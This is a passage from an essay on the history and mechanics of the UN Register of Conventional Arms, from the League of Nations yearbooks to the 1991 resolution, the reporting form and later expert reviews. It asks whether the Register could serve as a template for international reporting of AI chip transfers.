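# The UN Register of Conventional Arms as a Template for Reporting AI Hardware Transfers

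## What the UN arms register is and why AI chips are compared with weapons

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (the Register) is a public record of the international trade in major weapons. The UN General Assembly created the Register by resolution in December 1991 and calls on every member state to report each year how many tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) collects the reports and publishes them in an online database.

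More recently, AI policy researchers have looked for ways governments could track the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists an international registry of such chips as one option. The Register is an obvious precedent because states have been reporting shipments of strategically important hardware to it for more than thirty years. How good a precedent it is depends on what those reports contain and how similar AI chips are to weapons such as tanks.

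### What states report

The seven main categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Armed drones count as aircraft or helicopters. Each category has a short physical definition. A battle tank, for instance, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a high-velocity gun of at least 75 millimetres. The seven categories cover the weapons an army needs to attack. UNODA also asks for transfers of small arms and light weapons, such as rifles and machine guns, under somewhat looser terms.

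A submission, the document a state sends for one calendar year, can be very brief. Wezeman, George and Wezeman (2024) explain in *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* that the minimum is one total per category for each partner country. A state that received ten tanks of one type and fifteen of another from the same supplier can just write 25. Model names and remarks are optional, though many states add them. A state that traded nothing should send a nil report to confirm it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it had nothing to report or forgot to send the form.

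A "transfer" is generally an export or import of an item from one state to another, but each reporting scheme defines it differently. For the Register, both title to the equipment and control over it must pass to the other state, according to the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs' *United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2001), a booklet of instructions for states. Suppose country A stations a tank battalion in allied country B. If A ships twenty more tanks to its battalion, neither country reports the shipment, because A still owns and controls the tanks. If A later sells the battalion's tanks to B, both countries report a transfer, even though the tanks were already in B.

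The General Assembly also invites states "in a position to do so" to report their holdings and their procurement through national production. Holdings are the weapons that a state's armed forces have at a given date, whether in active units, in reserve or in storage. Procurement through national production covers weapons that a state acquires from its own industry, which are not reported as transfers because they never cross a border. Wezeman and colleagues point out that this arrangement is lopsided, because a country that buys its weapons abroad reveals most of what it acquires, while a country with a large arms industry can fill in the whole form and reveal rather little.

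Reporting is voluntary, and UN officials don't inspect depots to verify what states report. The 2001 booklet instructs staff to enter data as submitted, even when a state has listed equipment outside the seven categories. The only check is that the exporter and importer each report the same deal, so anyone can compare the two reports. In a 2022 text kept in GunPolicy.org's literature library, UNODA described this as a built-in verification mechanism and conceded that not all reported transfers match. Mismatches can occur without anyone lying, because officials in the two countries may interpret a category differently.

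Although reporting is voluntary, UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the global arms trade by volume. It attributes this to fairly consistent reporting by the largest exporters. One large exporter's submission shows the purchases of dozens of customers, including those that never report. The estimate does not cover weapons that stay in the country that made them.

### How information might calm rivals

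Diplomats classify the Register as a confidence-building measure, a step such as exchanging information that is meant to lower the risk that states misread each other's military intentions. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed on voluntary notification and observation of major military activities. Earlier measures of the same kind include the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. Some later measures were stronger, such as the Vienna Document of 1990, which provided for on-site inspections in Europe.

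UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* lists many confidence-building measures, from hotlines to joint sports events for soldiers. It places exchanges of data on arms transfers, holdings and national procurement under communication, and missions to verify such data under a separate heading. The Register is an undemanding confidence-building measure because it has no such missions.

The United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991), written by a group of government experts who recommended creating the register, sets out the reasoning behind it. When a state learns that a hostile neighbour is buying tanks but doesn't know how many, a cautious general staff assumes a high number and orders enough to match it. The neighbour notices the order, makes the same kind of guess, and orders more. The experts argued that if both states had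 published their purchases at the start, neither would have needed to plan against an exaggerated estimate, and an arms race driven by misperception might have slowed. They also saw some value in volunteering information because it shows a readiness to talk.

The experts also expected the register to give early warning. Comparing annual reports that use the same format can reveal a build-up while there is still time for diplomacy.

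These two benefits conflict more than official descriptions suggest. Information calms a rival when the truth is milder than the rival feared, but alarms it when the truth is worse. The 1991 group acknowledged that states would be unlikely to hold back if the figures showed only that a hostile neighbour was acquiring a significantly higher military capability, and that in some cases publication might lead a state to buy more weapons than it otherwise would have. The group hoped that even then the figures would push governments to deal with the imbalance. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the diplomacy that follows, which a register cannot provide.

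Wezeman and colleagues, who draw on decades of tracking the arms trade at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that little about the numbers and types of major weapons traded stays secret for long. This partly supports the objection that serious rivals have intelligence services and don't need the register. The researchers still see a use for official figures. A government can more easily question a neighbour about a number the neighbour has itself reported than about a newspaper estimate.

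### What an AI chip is, and why anyone would count them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. The best known descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began using GPUs in earnest to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Sastry and colleagues do not count the chips in phones and game consoles as AI chips.

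Training a model means feeding it large quantities of data and adjusting its internal values, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Developers pay for them because models have tended to improve fairly predictably as the amount of computation grows. Sastry and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch showing that, between 2010 and early 2023, the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months. The computation a GPU delivers per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, then, the computation used grew about sixteenfold, while the amount a dollar could buy at most doubled. Developers had to make up most of the difference by buying more chips. In 2023, Amazon's cloud business announced a single machine that would contain 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

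Running a trained model can also take many chips. One copy may need only a few dozen, but a popular service needs thousands to answer many people at once. At Google, about 60 percent of the energy used for machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021 went to running models and the rest to training. A country's stock of AI chips therefore affects both how capable a model its companies can train and how widely they can use it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could estimate one another's AI capabilities from this kind of information, much as military planners estimate an army's strength from its tanks.

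Transfers of chips are easier to track than transfers of algorithms, data or trained models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object that is expensive to make, and the same capacity can't serve two customers at once. Chips also have measurable specifications, so one can calculate a shipment's total computing power as well as count the boxes.

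Few companies make advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at over 90 percent. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC depends. The market shares date from early 2024 or before and may well have changed. The parallel with arms is close here, because the 1991 experts also observed that only a small number of suppliers produce advanced weapons systems. In both trades, sales records from a few suppliers would show most of what buyers have.

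Governments already treat AI chips as strategic goods. The United States restricts sales of computing hardware to competing countries, and other states subsidise production at home. This is the main reason the chips are compared with weapons. Sastry and colleagues prefer a comparison with uranium, which is an input to a weapon and has large civilian uses. Uranium seems the better fit, but keeping records the way it is done for uranium would require much more than the arms register does, because international accounting for nuclear material involves inspectors.

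### Where the likeness breaks down

AI chips are mostly civilian goods. The 1991 experts faced a similar difficulty with equipment that has both military and civilian uses, which they called a "contentious problem". They considered classifying goods by their buyer, but saw that this would count fuel and medical supplies sold to an army as weapons. Chips are harder to classify because the same processor can handle a bank's customer service and a defence ministry's planning on the same day. Unlike a tank total, a chip total covers the whole economy and doesn't separate out military use, so a nervous rival could draw almost any conclusion from it.

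Private companies own most AI chips, so a government that wanted to report them would usually have to ask those companies for figures, whereas a defence ministry can count its own tanks. The 1991 group assumed that state authorities would have "comprehensive knowledge" of their arms exports and imports, which can't be assumed for chips. Outside China, most of the data centres able to train large models belong to a few cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This concentration makes the figures easier to collect but also more sensitive, because a national total drawn from three or four companies comes close to disclosing each company's business.

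AI chips also age quickly. If computation per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, a five-year-old chip offers at most a quarter of the computation that the same money buys in a new one. The definitions of the Register's categories have stayed largely the same since 1991, but a threshold for AI chips could hardly last that long. Submissions are due by 31 May for the previous calendar year, so a delivery made in January may be seventeen months old before anyone has to report it. At the pace of 2010 to 2023, the computation used to train leading models would double nearly three times in that period.

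Finally, a developer can rent chips in another country and use them over a network, whereas a tank has to be where the fighting is. Most AI development happens on rented chips. Under the Register's rule about title and control, renting chips abroad wouldn't count as a transfer. If the rule applied to companies as it does to armies, a company's shipment to its own data centre abroad wouldn't count either, as in the example of the battalion and its twenty extra tanks.

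Puscas found in 2024 that governments often called for confidence-building measures for AI but had not held advanced discussions about what they might contain. According to the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General has asked an advisory board to consider confidence-building measures in international security generally in 2026 and 2027. Anyone designing a reporting scheme for chips must therefore rely largely on older cases, and the Register offers three decades of evidence, some of it discouraging. UNODA (2026) counted 75 submissions in 2025 from the UN's 193 member states. Would yearly voluntary reports tell rival states anything useful about each other's AI hardware, and would those states keep sending them?

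## How the Gulf War produced a register of arms transfers (1925 to 1991)

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, published official figures on the international arms trade from 1925 to 1938. Its founders had wanted something stronger, as many people thought after the First World War that regulating arms sales would help keep the peace. Under a 1919 convention, a League office would have collected and published copies of all arms export licences. Twenty-three states signed the convention, but the arms-producing countries had agreed to ratify it only if all of them did. The United States did not, so it never took effect.

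The League settled for a statistical yearbook. The first volume covered 23 countries, and the last covered 60 countries and 64 colonies, protectorates and mandated territories. The United Nations study of 1991, which reviewed these early efforts, criticises the yearbook's contents. League staff worked from national trade statistics, which gave the value of imports and exports but not the number of weapons. Countries classified and valued arms in different ways, so their figures were not reliably comparable. Tanks, heavy artillery, warships and military aircraft hardly appeared because of how governments compiled their trade statistics. A separate *Armaments Yearbook* summarised the strength and equipment of armed forces, and some editions also had data on production and trade.

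The yearbooks set no limits on anyone, and their trade figures omitted weapons that a country built for itself. Delegates at a conference in Geneva had already argued over this omission in 1925, when a draft convention would have required publicity for arms transfers but not for arms production. That draft never acquired legal force. A League committee produced a new draft in 1929 that also covered production. In 1935 a committee of the World Disarmament Conference agreed unanimously that the world needed effective controls on both, but its members disagreed about what governments should publish and who should control what. Rearmament then overtook the discussion. Better statistics would probably not have changed much, because publicity can correct mistaken fears, but most of the fears were justified by the late 1930s.

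After 1945 governments had less interest in publicizing arms transfers. They now controlled most arms sales and used them to support allies, and dozens of newly independent states were equipping their first armies. Malta proposed a system of publicity through the UN in 1965. In 1968 Denmark and three co-sponsors proposed only that the Secretary-General ask states what they thought of a register. Neither proposal succeeded. In 1976 thirteen countries asked for a factual study of arms transfers, but the draft grew to include production, and a majority voted to adjourn the debate. The United States and the Soviet Union held four rounds of talks on restraining their sales in 1977 and 1978, then stopped. The Stockholm institute SIPRI had begun publishing an unofficial register, compiled from public sources, in its first yearbook at the end of the 1960s.

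### Iraq's arsenal and the case for openness

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 with an army it had built up during the 1980s, and an American-led coalition drove it out early in 1991. The arms trade came to look like a cause of the war. Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf (1993), in *Arms Watch*, SIPRI's review of the Register's first year, trace much of the impetus for a register to investigative reporters, who published lists of the firms that had supplied Iraq and what each had sold. Some governments then began to release more about their own exports. The five permanent members of the Security Council were in an awkward position because they had been the world's five leading arms exporters for most of the 1980s.

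Many governments concluded that openness would have given warning of Iraq's build-up, but this is only partly convincing. The sellers knew what they had sold, and SIPRI had been publishing lists of deliveries by type and model for two decades. But nobody had an official total. SIPRI's director, Adam Daniel Rotfeld, argues in the foreword to *Arms Watch* that this matters because a government that wants to stall a discussion can always dispute the numbers. This is a more modest but stronger argument for a register than early warning.

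A UN expert group was already studying arms transfers when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Colombia and Italy had introduced draft resolutions on the subject in November 1988, and the General Assembly merged them into a request for a study that December, twenty months before the invasion. Experts from 18 countries met four times between January 1990 and July 1991. The group included an American, a Soviet and a British member but nobody from France or China.

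The change in the group's ambitions is the best evidence of the war's effect. In 1990 its first chairman, the Italian ambassador Eugenio Plaja, told a UN symposium that a general register "might prove somewhat difficult to establish in the first instance" and recommended not overlooking smaller regional or bilateral steps. In July 1991 the group, now chaired by a British defence export official, unanimously recommended a universal register "as soon as possible". The war persuaded people who had thought a register premature that they could get one, though the proposal itself predated the war.

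The experts kept the design simple. They listed many details that states might disclose about a sale, including the price, the performance of the weapons and any training included. They warned that disclosing everything might not be widely acceptable, for security and commercial reasons, and suggested starting with the supplier, the recipient, the delivery date, the type of weapon and the quantity. They also expected most suppliers to give details only if their customers agreed. Their model was a UN scheme for reporting military spending, which was voluntary and had about 40 participants. A voluntary register would need no treaty and could start before every country had joined. Procedures for resolving discrepancies or verifying the data could wait for "the longer term".

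### The five powers' talks

Meanwhile, the five permanent members of the Security Council tried to restrain the trade itself, and in July 1991 they began talks on how to hold back destabilising sales. According to Laurance and colleagues, they reached some agreement on which categories of weapon to discuss but could not agree on whether to apply controls to orders or to deliveries. The disagreement mattered because, to prevent a sale, the five would have had to judge one another's customers and decide that the sale was destabilising before the weapons arrived.

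Chalmers and Greene (1994), two peace researchers at the University of Bradford, give a more political account of the breakdown. They say the talks stalled in late 1992, when China objected to an American sale of fighter aircraft to Taiwan. The two explanations are compatible, because the five would never have agreed on a customer like Taiwan. Money also played a part, since defence ministries were ordering less as the Cold War ended and arms manufacturers wanted foreign sales to make up the difference.

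Proposals for regional limits on weapons, inspired by the 1990 treaty that capped conventional forces in Europe, did no better. Governments in the Middle East and East Asia showed little will to negotiate, and it was hard to define a fair balance among several rivals. Chalmers and Greene judged in 1994 that, of the initiatives that followed the war, only the register survived as a significant global agreement on conventional arms.

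### What resolution 46/36 L asked for

The governments of the European Community and Japan proposed the register to the General Assembly in the autumn of 1991. At first they called it a "Register of International Arms Transfers", and it covered only transfers. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), usually cited as resolution 46/36 L, has a broader name and a slightly broader scope.

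In the resolution, the Assembly declared its determination to prevent the "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms" and expected openness to build confidence, ease tensions and help states exercise restraint. It did not define an excessive accumulation, and it reaffirmed that states have the right to acquire arms to defend themselves. A state could therefore report a very large purchase without admitting to anything improper.

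The requests to states are much smaller, and one is weaker than the other. The Assembly "calls upon" all members to provide data each year on their imports and exports in seven categories of major weapons. It only "invites" them to add "available background information" on their military holdings, their procurement through national production and their relevant policies. States were free to ignore either request, but a government could more easily defend withholding data on its holdings, because the Assembly had plainly asked only for the transfer data.

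The Assembly made the invitation "pending the expansion of the Register", and it wrote the rest of the text expecting that expansion. A panel of technical experts was to report within a year on how to achieve "early expansion" to more categories of weapon and to holdings and national production. A second group was to review the whole scheme in 1994, after states had sent their views.

### The objections and the bargain

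Importers saw at once that the original proposal would reveal the arms they received but not the arms that producers kept, the same weakness that had divided the Geneva conference in 1925. Cuba made this argument most fully when the resolution came to the vote on 9 December 1991, as the UN General Assembly's *Provisional verbatim record of the 66th meeting* (1991) shows. Importers would have to report everything they received, but the Cuban delegate said the main producers exported only 5 to 15 percent of their output. On those figures, at least 85 percent of the producers' output would never appear in the Register. The delegate gave no source for the percentages, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

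Pakistan wanted the register to treat production, stockpiles and transfers of arms technology the same way as transfers of finished weapons. Algeria and Syria complained that it left out the most destructive weapons. This was a serious complaint because a state that relied on tanks and aircraft would have to disclose them, while a nuclear-armed rival would not have to disclose its warheads. Uganda worried that donors might use the figures to set conditions on development aid.

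Lithuania, newly independent, supported the resolution but doubted that it could comply. It was supposed to report weapons entering and leaving its territory, but Soviet forces were still stationed there without its consent and did not tell it what weapons they had. In 1992, technical experts added the rule about title and control, which resolved this kind of case.

Some of the critics had tried to rewrite the proposal in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *Amendments to draft resolution* (1991), dated 14 November, would have included production, stockpiles, delivery systems and transfers of arms technology in the register from the start. The sponsors compromised by inviting states to report holdings and national production and promising to expand the register later, a promise that has gone largely unfulfilled. They kept nuclear and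 other weapons of mass destruction out of the register and referred that question to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, along with the transfer of high technology with military uses. The importers thus got each of their demands onto the agenda, but the producers accepted no new request stronger than an invitation.

The vote on 9 December was 150 in favour and none against, with Cuba and Iraq abstaining. Another 14 of the 166 members did not vote, including China, which gave no explanation at the meeting, and El Salvador and Sudan, which said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour.

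Support was weaker than the vote count suggests. Cuba had voted against the draft in committee and abstained in the final vote after several sponsors lobbied it. North Korea and Singapore moved from abstaining to voting in favour, though North Korea's delegate still called the text insufficient. Singapore explained that it had abstained in committee because the Netherlands had introduced amendments orally at the last minute, leaving no time to consult the government at home. Syria had voted for the draft in committee in the hope that those amendments met its concerns, but after reading them properly it did not take part in the final vote. Several of the 150 supporters, including Pakistan, Algeria and Iran, said on record that they wanted a more comprehensive register.

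### Why states agreed in 1991

Laurance and colleagues attribute the agreement to the shock of the Gulf War combined with the end of the Cold War. Earlier failures support this explanation. Denmark's 1968 proposal only asked governments for their opinions, and it still failed. Asking for little was evidently not enough to win agreement while the two largest exporters were arming rival blocs. But the Cold War ended in the same two years as the Gulf crisis, so nobody can tell how much the crisis itself contributed.

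The shock of the war was not enough on its own either. It also prompted the regional proposals and the five powers' talks, which failed because they would have required governments to give up weapons or sales. The register required officials only to report deliveries that had already taken place. Ian Anthony, who led SIPRI's work on the arms trade, wrote in the preface to *Arms Watch* that the real choice was between a voluntary, limited register and no register. This seems right, given that the alternatives failed.

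Nearly all governments also accepted that large build-ups of arms were dangerous and that secrecy made them worse, but they agreed on much less beyond that. Pakistan's delegate blamed the accumulation of arms on territorial disputes, foreign occupation and regional powers' ambitions, none of which a register would address. This limited agreement was enough because governments were committing to little.

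Sponsors of a chip register would face a similar bargain. A government that imports all its AI chips could raise nearly the same objection as Cuba. If the sponsors responded by promising to cover domestic production later, that government could point to what happened to the 1991 promise.

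## The reporting form and the first submissions (1992 and 1993)

Resolution 46/36 L listed seven categories of weapon but included no reporting form and barely defined imports and exports. In 1992 a panel of government experts from 17 countries spent five weeks on these details under the Dutch ambassador Hendrik Wagenmakers. Herbert Wulf of SIPRI advised the panel, and *Arms Watch*, by Laurance and colleagues, reprints his account of the panel's arguments.

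The experts worked by consensus and were still trading concessions on the last day. China and Egypt, supported by most of the other developing countries, wanted to redefine the categories and add to them. France, Britain and the United States wanted to stay close to the resolution's text. The panel adjusted most of the definitions, added no categories and left expansion to the review planned for 1994.

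The scheme was cheap. UN staff estimated that it would need three extra posts at $228,000 a year, plus about $125,000 for computer systems. The General Assembly endorsed the panel's procedures in December 1992. According to the UN summary of the resolution, the Assembly called for the first data by 30 April 1993.

### Weapons for attack

Wagenmakers explained that the categories covered weapons "indispensable for surprise attacks and large-scale offensive military actions", which were also relatively easy to identify and record. The first five categories closely resembled those in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The resolution's drafters added warships and missiles.

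| Category | Limits in the 1991 resolution | Main changes by the 1992 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a gun of at least 75 mm | None |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Room for a squad of at least four infantrymen, or a weapon of at least 20 mm, or an anti-tank missile launcher | Gun limit lowered to 12.5 mm; any missile launcher counts |
| Large-calibre artillery | At least 100 mm | None |
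| Combat aircraft | No numerical limit; armed and equipped to attack targets | Reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions added |
| Attack helicopters | No numerical limit; guided weapons and a system for aiming them | Unguided and anti-submarine weapons added |
| Warships | At least 850 tonnes | Limit lowered to 750 tonnes; smaller ships count if their missiles or torpedoes have a range of at least 25 km |
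| Missiles and launchers | Guided, with a range of at least 25 km | Unguided rockets added; ground-to-air missiles removed |

The panel never agreed on what makes a weapon offensive. China's expert wanted to include aircraft used for in-flight refuelling, command and early warning, because they can help an air force attack. The other experts would accept only specialised versions of combat aircraft. China also wanted to leave out defensive missiles, and the panel agreed to exclude those fired from the ground at aircraft, though similar missiles mounted on ships still count.

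The panel disagreed over whether to count small, fast boats armed with missiles as warships. These boats usually displace about 250 tonnes or less, and countries sell more of them than of larger warships. The British expert thought it was enough to report the missiles and treat the boat as a platform for them. Most of the panel disagreed, so the boats count if their weapons have enough range.

Ease of counting mattered at least as much as military logic in deciding what states must report. A state has to report an old tank but not a tanker aircraft, though the aircraft may add more to the state's ability to attack. Some limits have since changed. In 2003, for example, an expert group recommended lowering the artillery limit to 75 millimetres (United Nations, 2016).

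### The form, column by column

States receive one page for exports and another for imports, with the same layout. Column A lists the seven categories. An official enters the other country in column B (the final importer on the export page, the final exporter on the import page) and the number of items in column C.

These three columns are the minimum, so a state can report ten tanks of one type and fifteen of another as 25 tanks. It may list each type on a separate line but is not expected to.

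Column D is for the state of origin, if that is not the exporter. In its submission for 1992, India reported sending four armoured vehicles to the Maldives, two of British origin and two of Soviet origin. Column E is for an intermediate location, such as a country where engineers fit imported missiles to a new combat aircraft before sending both to the buyer. Wezeman and colleagues found that states seldom fill in either column.

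The last two columns, headed "Remarks", are for describing the item and commenting on the transfer. A state might name the model there or explain that the equipment is obsolete. The panel argued over these columns more than anything else on the form. The Brazilian and Italian experts pointed out that, without a model name, the form would not distinguish a light aircraft with a machine gun from a modern fighter armed with missiles. Several experts from industrialised countries replied that detail could harm national security and that a simple form would attract more participants. Many developing countries had opposed a register, but their experts now argued for more detail because they wanted any register that was set up to be useful. Remarks were voluntary, or "very voluntary" in one expert's words, and the panel left a small gap on the page between them and the other columns to show this.

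Britain and the United States also insisted on a single total for missiles and launchers. In the corrected example in the United Nations' *Report on the Register of Conventional Arms* (1992), a country that imports six launchers, 100 missiles for them and 500 missiles for other weapons, such as aircraft, enters 606. A reader cannot tell from that total how many launchers the country imported. A total that combined different models of AI chip would have the same defect.

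### What counts as a transfer, and when

The panel stated that it "did not attempt to define arms transfers", but it offered guidance based on the rule about title and control. For example, if a host country gives tanks to foreign troops stationed on its soil, the troops' home country has imported them, even though the tanks have not crossed a border. Sales, gifts and barter all count as transfers, but smuggled weapons don't.

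The Register records deliveries rather than orders or export licences. *Implementing the Arms Trade Treaty*, a paper by Kytömäki, Holtom and Bromley written for the negotiations on that later treaty, explains the trade-off between licence and delivery data. A government that licenses exports already has the licence data on file, but a company may not use its licence, may use only part of it, or may ship the goods much later. Delivery figures are therefore a better guide to what a buyer has received, but the government has to find out what was shipped.

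The panel could not agree on when a delivery takes effect, because national practices varied too much. It told states to follow their own criteria and invited them to explain them in their submissions. In 2001 the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs acknowledged that there was still no common definition of a transfer.

Germany reported the export of a submarine to South Korea for 1992 because the two sides signed the papers that year. In early 1993 the submarine was still on sea trials under the German flag, and South Korea did not list it for 1992. Laurance and colleagues expected it to appear in South Korea's submission for 1993. If both governments followed their own rules, the sale would show up as a mismatch in both years, even though neither had misreported it.

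The Register also leaves out many weapons built under licence, because it treats foreign designs assembled in the buyer's own country as national production, which states need not report. SIPRI ranked India as the developing world's largest arms importer in 1992, but most of that trade was licensed production, so India's submission was short. The boundary between production and transfer is blurred, because "production" sometimes means unpacking a kit, bolting it together and painting it. Germany reported a submarine "kit" for India even though the rules did not require it.

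### Comparing the two sides' reports

Matched reports are the exporter's and the importer's separate reports of the same transfer. In the made-up example in the table below, countries A and B export weapons, countries C and D import them, and all four have sent submissions for the year.

| Transfer | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C, tanks | 40 | 40 | The two sides agree |
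| A to D, artillery | 30 | 22 | They disagree on the number |
| B to C, combat aircraft | 12 | Not listed | Only one side reports it |

A and C both reported 40 tanks, which is good evidence that C received them. Readers can't tell whether the tanks are new or forty years old unless one of the governments named the model. The reports also may not be independent, because officials in A and C may have agreed on the figure beforehand. Laurance and colleagues worried that such coordination would undermine the check.

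Both sides confirm that artillery was delivered, probably at least 22 guns. The other eight could have been at sea on 31 December, or D could have put them in a different category. One of the two governments could also be wrong or lying. If D lists eight more guns from A the following year and A doesn't, timing is the likely explanation.

The aircraft are harder to interpret. B has little reason to invent a sale, so C probably bought something. But C may regard the aircraft as trainers, may not have taken ownership yet, or may have preferred not to mention them. If C had sent no submission, we could not infer anything about this sale from its silence.

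B may also have sold missiles to D. If neither listed the sale, it would not appear in the table, and comparing the submissions would not reveal it.

### Who reported in 1993

Officials attended workshops in Tokyo, Buenos Aires, Warsaw and Florence early in 1993 to learn how the Register worked. By 25 September, 78 of the 186 invited governments had sent submissions covering 1992. Of these, 24 reported exports and 37 reported imports. Others sent nil reports or explanatory notes.

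Laurance and colleagues used SIPRI data to estimate how much of the trade these governments represented. Participating exporters accounted for 98 percent of the value of major arms exports in 1992, and participating importers accounted for about 65 percent of imports. North Korea and South Africa were the only significant exporters missing. Both percentages are probably too high, because a country's whole trade is treated as covered once it has sent a submission. Switzerland, for example, reported no exports, though SIPRI valued its exports that year at $83 million.

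The importers that did not report included many of the states that had most worried the Register's founders. Egypt, Israel and Libya were the only Middle Eastern countries to take part. But exporters' submissions filled much of the gap. Laurance and colleagues used the submissions of Saudi Arabia's five suppliers to reconstruct its missing import report. Saudi Arabia had received 483 armoured vehicles from Canada, Britain and the United States, 175 artillery pieces from France, 11 combat aircraft and more than 50,000 Brazilian rockets. They knew of no other suppliers of such weapons to the country that year, so they considered this a realistic picture. This method fails when the supplier does not report either, as was the case with North Korea.

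Much of the material in the submissions was already public, as many people had expected, but SIPRI's researchers learned of some sales for the first time, mostly of weapons for land warfare. Bulgaria had sent 210 artillery pieces to Syria, and China had sent 106 to Iran. SIPRI's records for the year listed 564 transferred artillery pieces, compared with 1,676 in the Register.

The Register counted 270 combat aircraft, against SIPRI's 447. Governments had used their freedom to decide what counted as a combat aircraft. Brazil sold training aircraft to Colombia, and Czechoslovakia sold training aircraft to Egypt. Public sources described both types as meeting the Register's definition. All four governments took part in the Register, but none of them listed these aircraft, so comparing their submissions would not have exposed the omission.

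### How often the two sides agreed

After removing duplicates, Laurance and colleagues counted 192 separate transfers in the submissions for 1992. They treated two figures as matching if they were within 15 percent of each other, so France's report of 26 guns transferred to Singapore matched Singapore's report of 24.

| Result | Transfers | Share of all 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides reported it, with matching numbers | 51 | 27% |
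| Both sides reported it, with different numbers | 17 | 9% |
| One side took part but did not list it | 73 | 38% |
| One side did not take part | 51 | 27% |

The low match rate is only partly due to governments that did not take part. The exporter and the importer both took part for 141 transfers, and their figures matched for 51 (36 percent).

Counting weapons instead of transfers lowers the match rate to 12 percent. But a rocket counts as one item, just as a warship does, and one shipment from Brazil to Saudi Arabia made up over two-thirds of the total. Without that shipment, the rate rises to 39 percent. If Saudi Arabia had confirmed the shipment, the rate would have been about 80 percent. Counting transfers is therefore a more useful measure of how well the check worked, though it gives a sale of one tank as much weight as a sale of 500.

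Almost all the disagreements over numbers involved American exports. The United States reported sending Greece 492 tanks and Japan 109 missiles and launchers, but Greece reported receiving 347 and Japan 76. These allies supported the Register, so different procedures are a more likely cause than deceit. The figures agreed when NATO members passed on weapons they had to remove under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Greece and the United States both reported 72 howitzers, for instance. Laurance and colleagues don't explain why, but the treaty had already obliged these governments to keep detailed counts of such weapons.

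Joint production probably explains some of the transfers that only one side listed. Germany reported five deliveries of rockets, 6,462 in all, to Britain, France and Italy, but none of the three listed them. The weapon was a joint project, so the recipients may not have considered the rockets imports. Definitions also caused problems, especially for ships, where the exporter's and importer's reports matched in only four of 33 cases. Malta listed seven patrol boats that were most likely too small and too lightly armed to qualify. Britain listed several items with the remark "Obsolete equipment for museums".

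Thirty-one states used the remarks columns, which helped clarify their reports. For example, Britain reported importing 6,888 missiles and launchers from Germany, which could have meant almost any mixture. Germany's description showed that all 6,888 were artillery rockets of one model.

Laurance and colleagues found no evidence of cheating and thought they could explain all the discrepancies in other ways. Their explanations are plausible, but many are guesses about what officials had in mind. A government that wanted to hide a purchase could leave it out of its report and blame the loose definitions if anyone asked.

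The mismatches persisted. More than two decades later, *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019) still found problems with the quality of submissions. In another comparison of exporters' and importers' reports, SIPRI found "big discrepancies" and concluded that some submissions were incomplete or wrong. It also pointed to differences over definitions and what to report, which had been causing mismatches since the first year.

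## How expert groups revised the weapon categories (1994 to 2025)

The 1991 resolution anticipated an "early expansion" of the Register, and the 1992 panel left that task to a review planned for 1994. Eleven groups of government experts have reviewed the Register, the latest in 2024 and 2025, and it still has seven main categories. The groups lowered two numerical limits, added one kind of missile, expanded the definitions to include armed drones, and attached small arms as a supplement.

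### How a revision happens

A revision starts when the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General, usually every three years, to report on the Register with the help of an expert group. Around 15 to 20 states each send a member. The 2016 group wanted the next group to have at least 20 members, but the 2019 group had 15, as its chair told the Assembly's First Committee.

The members of these expert groups represent governments. Everyone listed with the 2016 group's report came from a foreign ministry, a defence ministry or a mission to the UN. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council had an official in the group.

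Each group meets for three separate weeks. UNODA scheduled the latest group's sessions for December 2024 in New York, February 2025 in Geneva and May 2025 in New York. The UN official Adedeji Ebo (2024) opened the first session, where the chair, María Jimena Schiaffino of Argentina, explained the purpose of each week. In the first week, members share ideas, and some volunteer to develop proposals before the next session. In the second, they discuss those proposals and draft the factual parts of the report, then consult their governments. In the third, they settle the recommendations and adopt the report.

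The group decides by consensus. It adopts a text only if nobody objects, so a single member can stop a change. Formal meetings are closed, but outside researchers may brief the group in informal sessions.

The Assembly normally accepts a group's recommendations, so the group effectively makes the decision. The Assembly endorsed the recommendations of all seven groups that met between 1994 and 2013. Outsiders seldom learn who blocked a proposal. In 2016 the group introduced objections with phrases such as "the view was noted" and didn't say which states had raised them. Much more is public about the quarrels on the 1992 panel because Wulf wrote an account of it.

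### Lower limits and one more missile

The first three groups made useful changes to the Register but left its categories alone, although states had been promised an expansion. The 1997 group moved the deadline for submissions from 30 April to 31 May and encouraged states to use the "Remarks" column. The 2000 group proposed regional workshops and a simpler form for nil reports.

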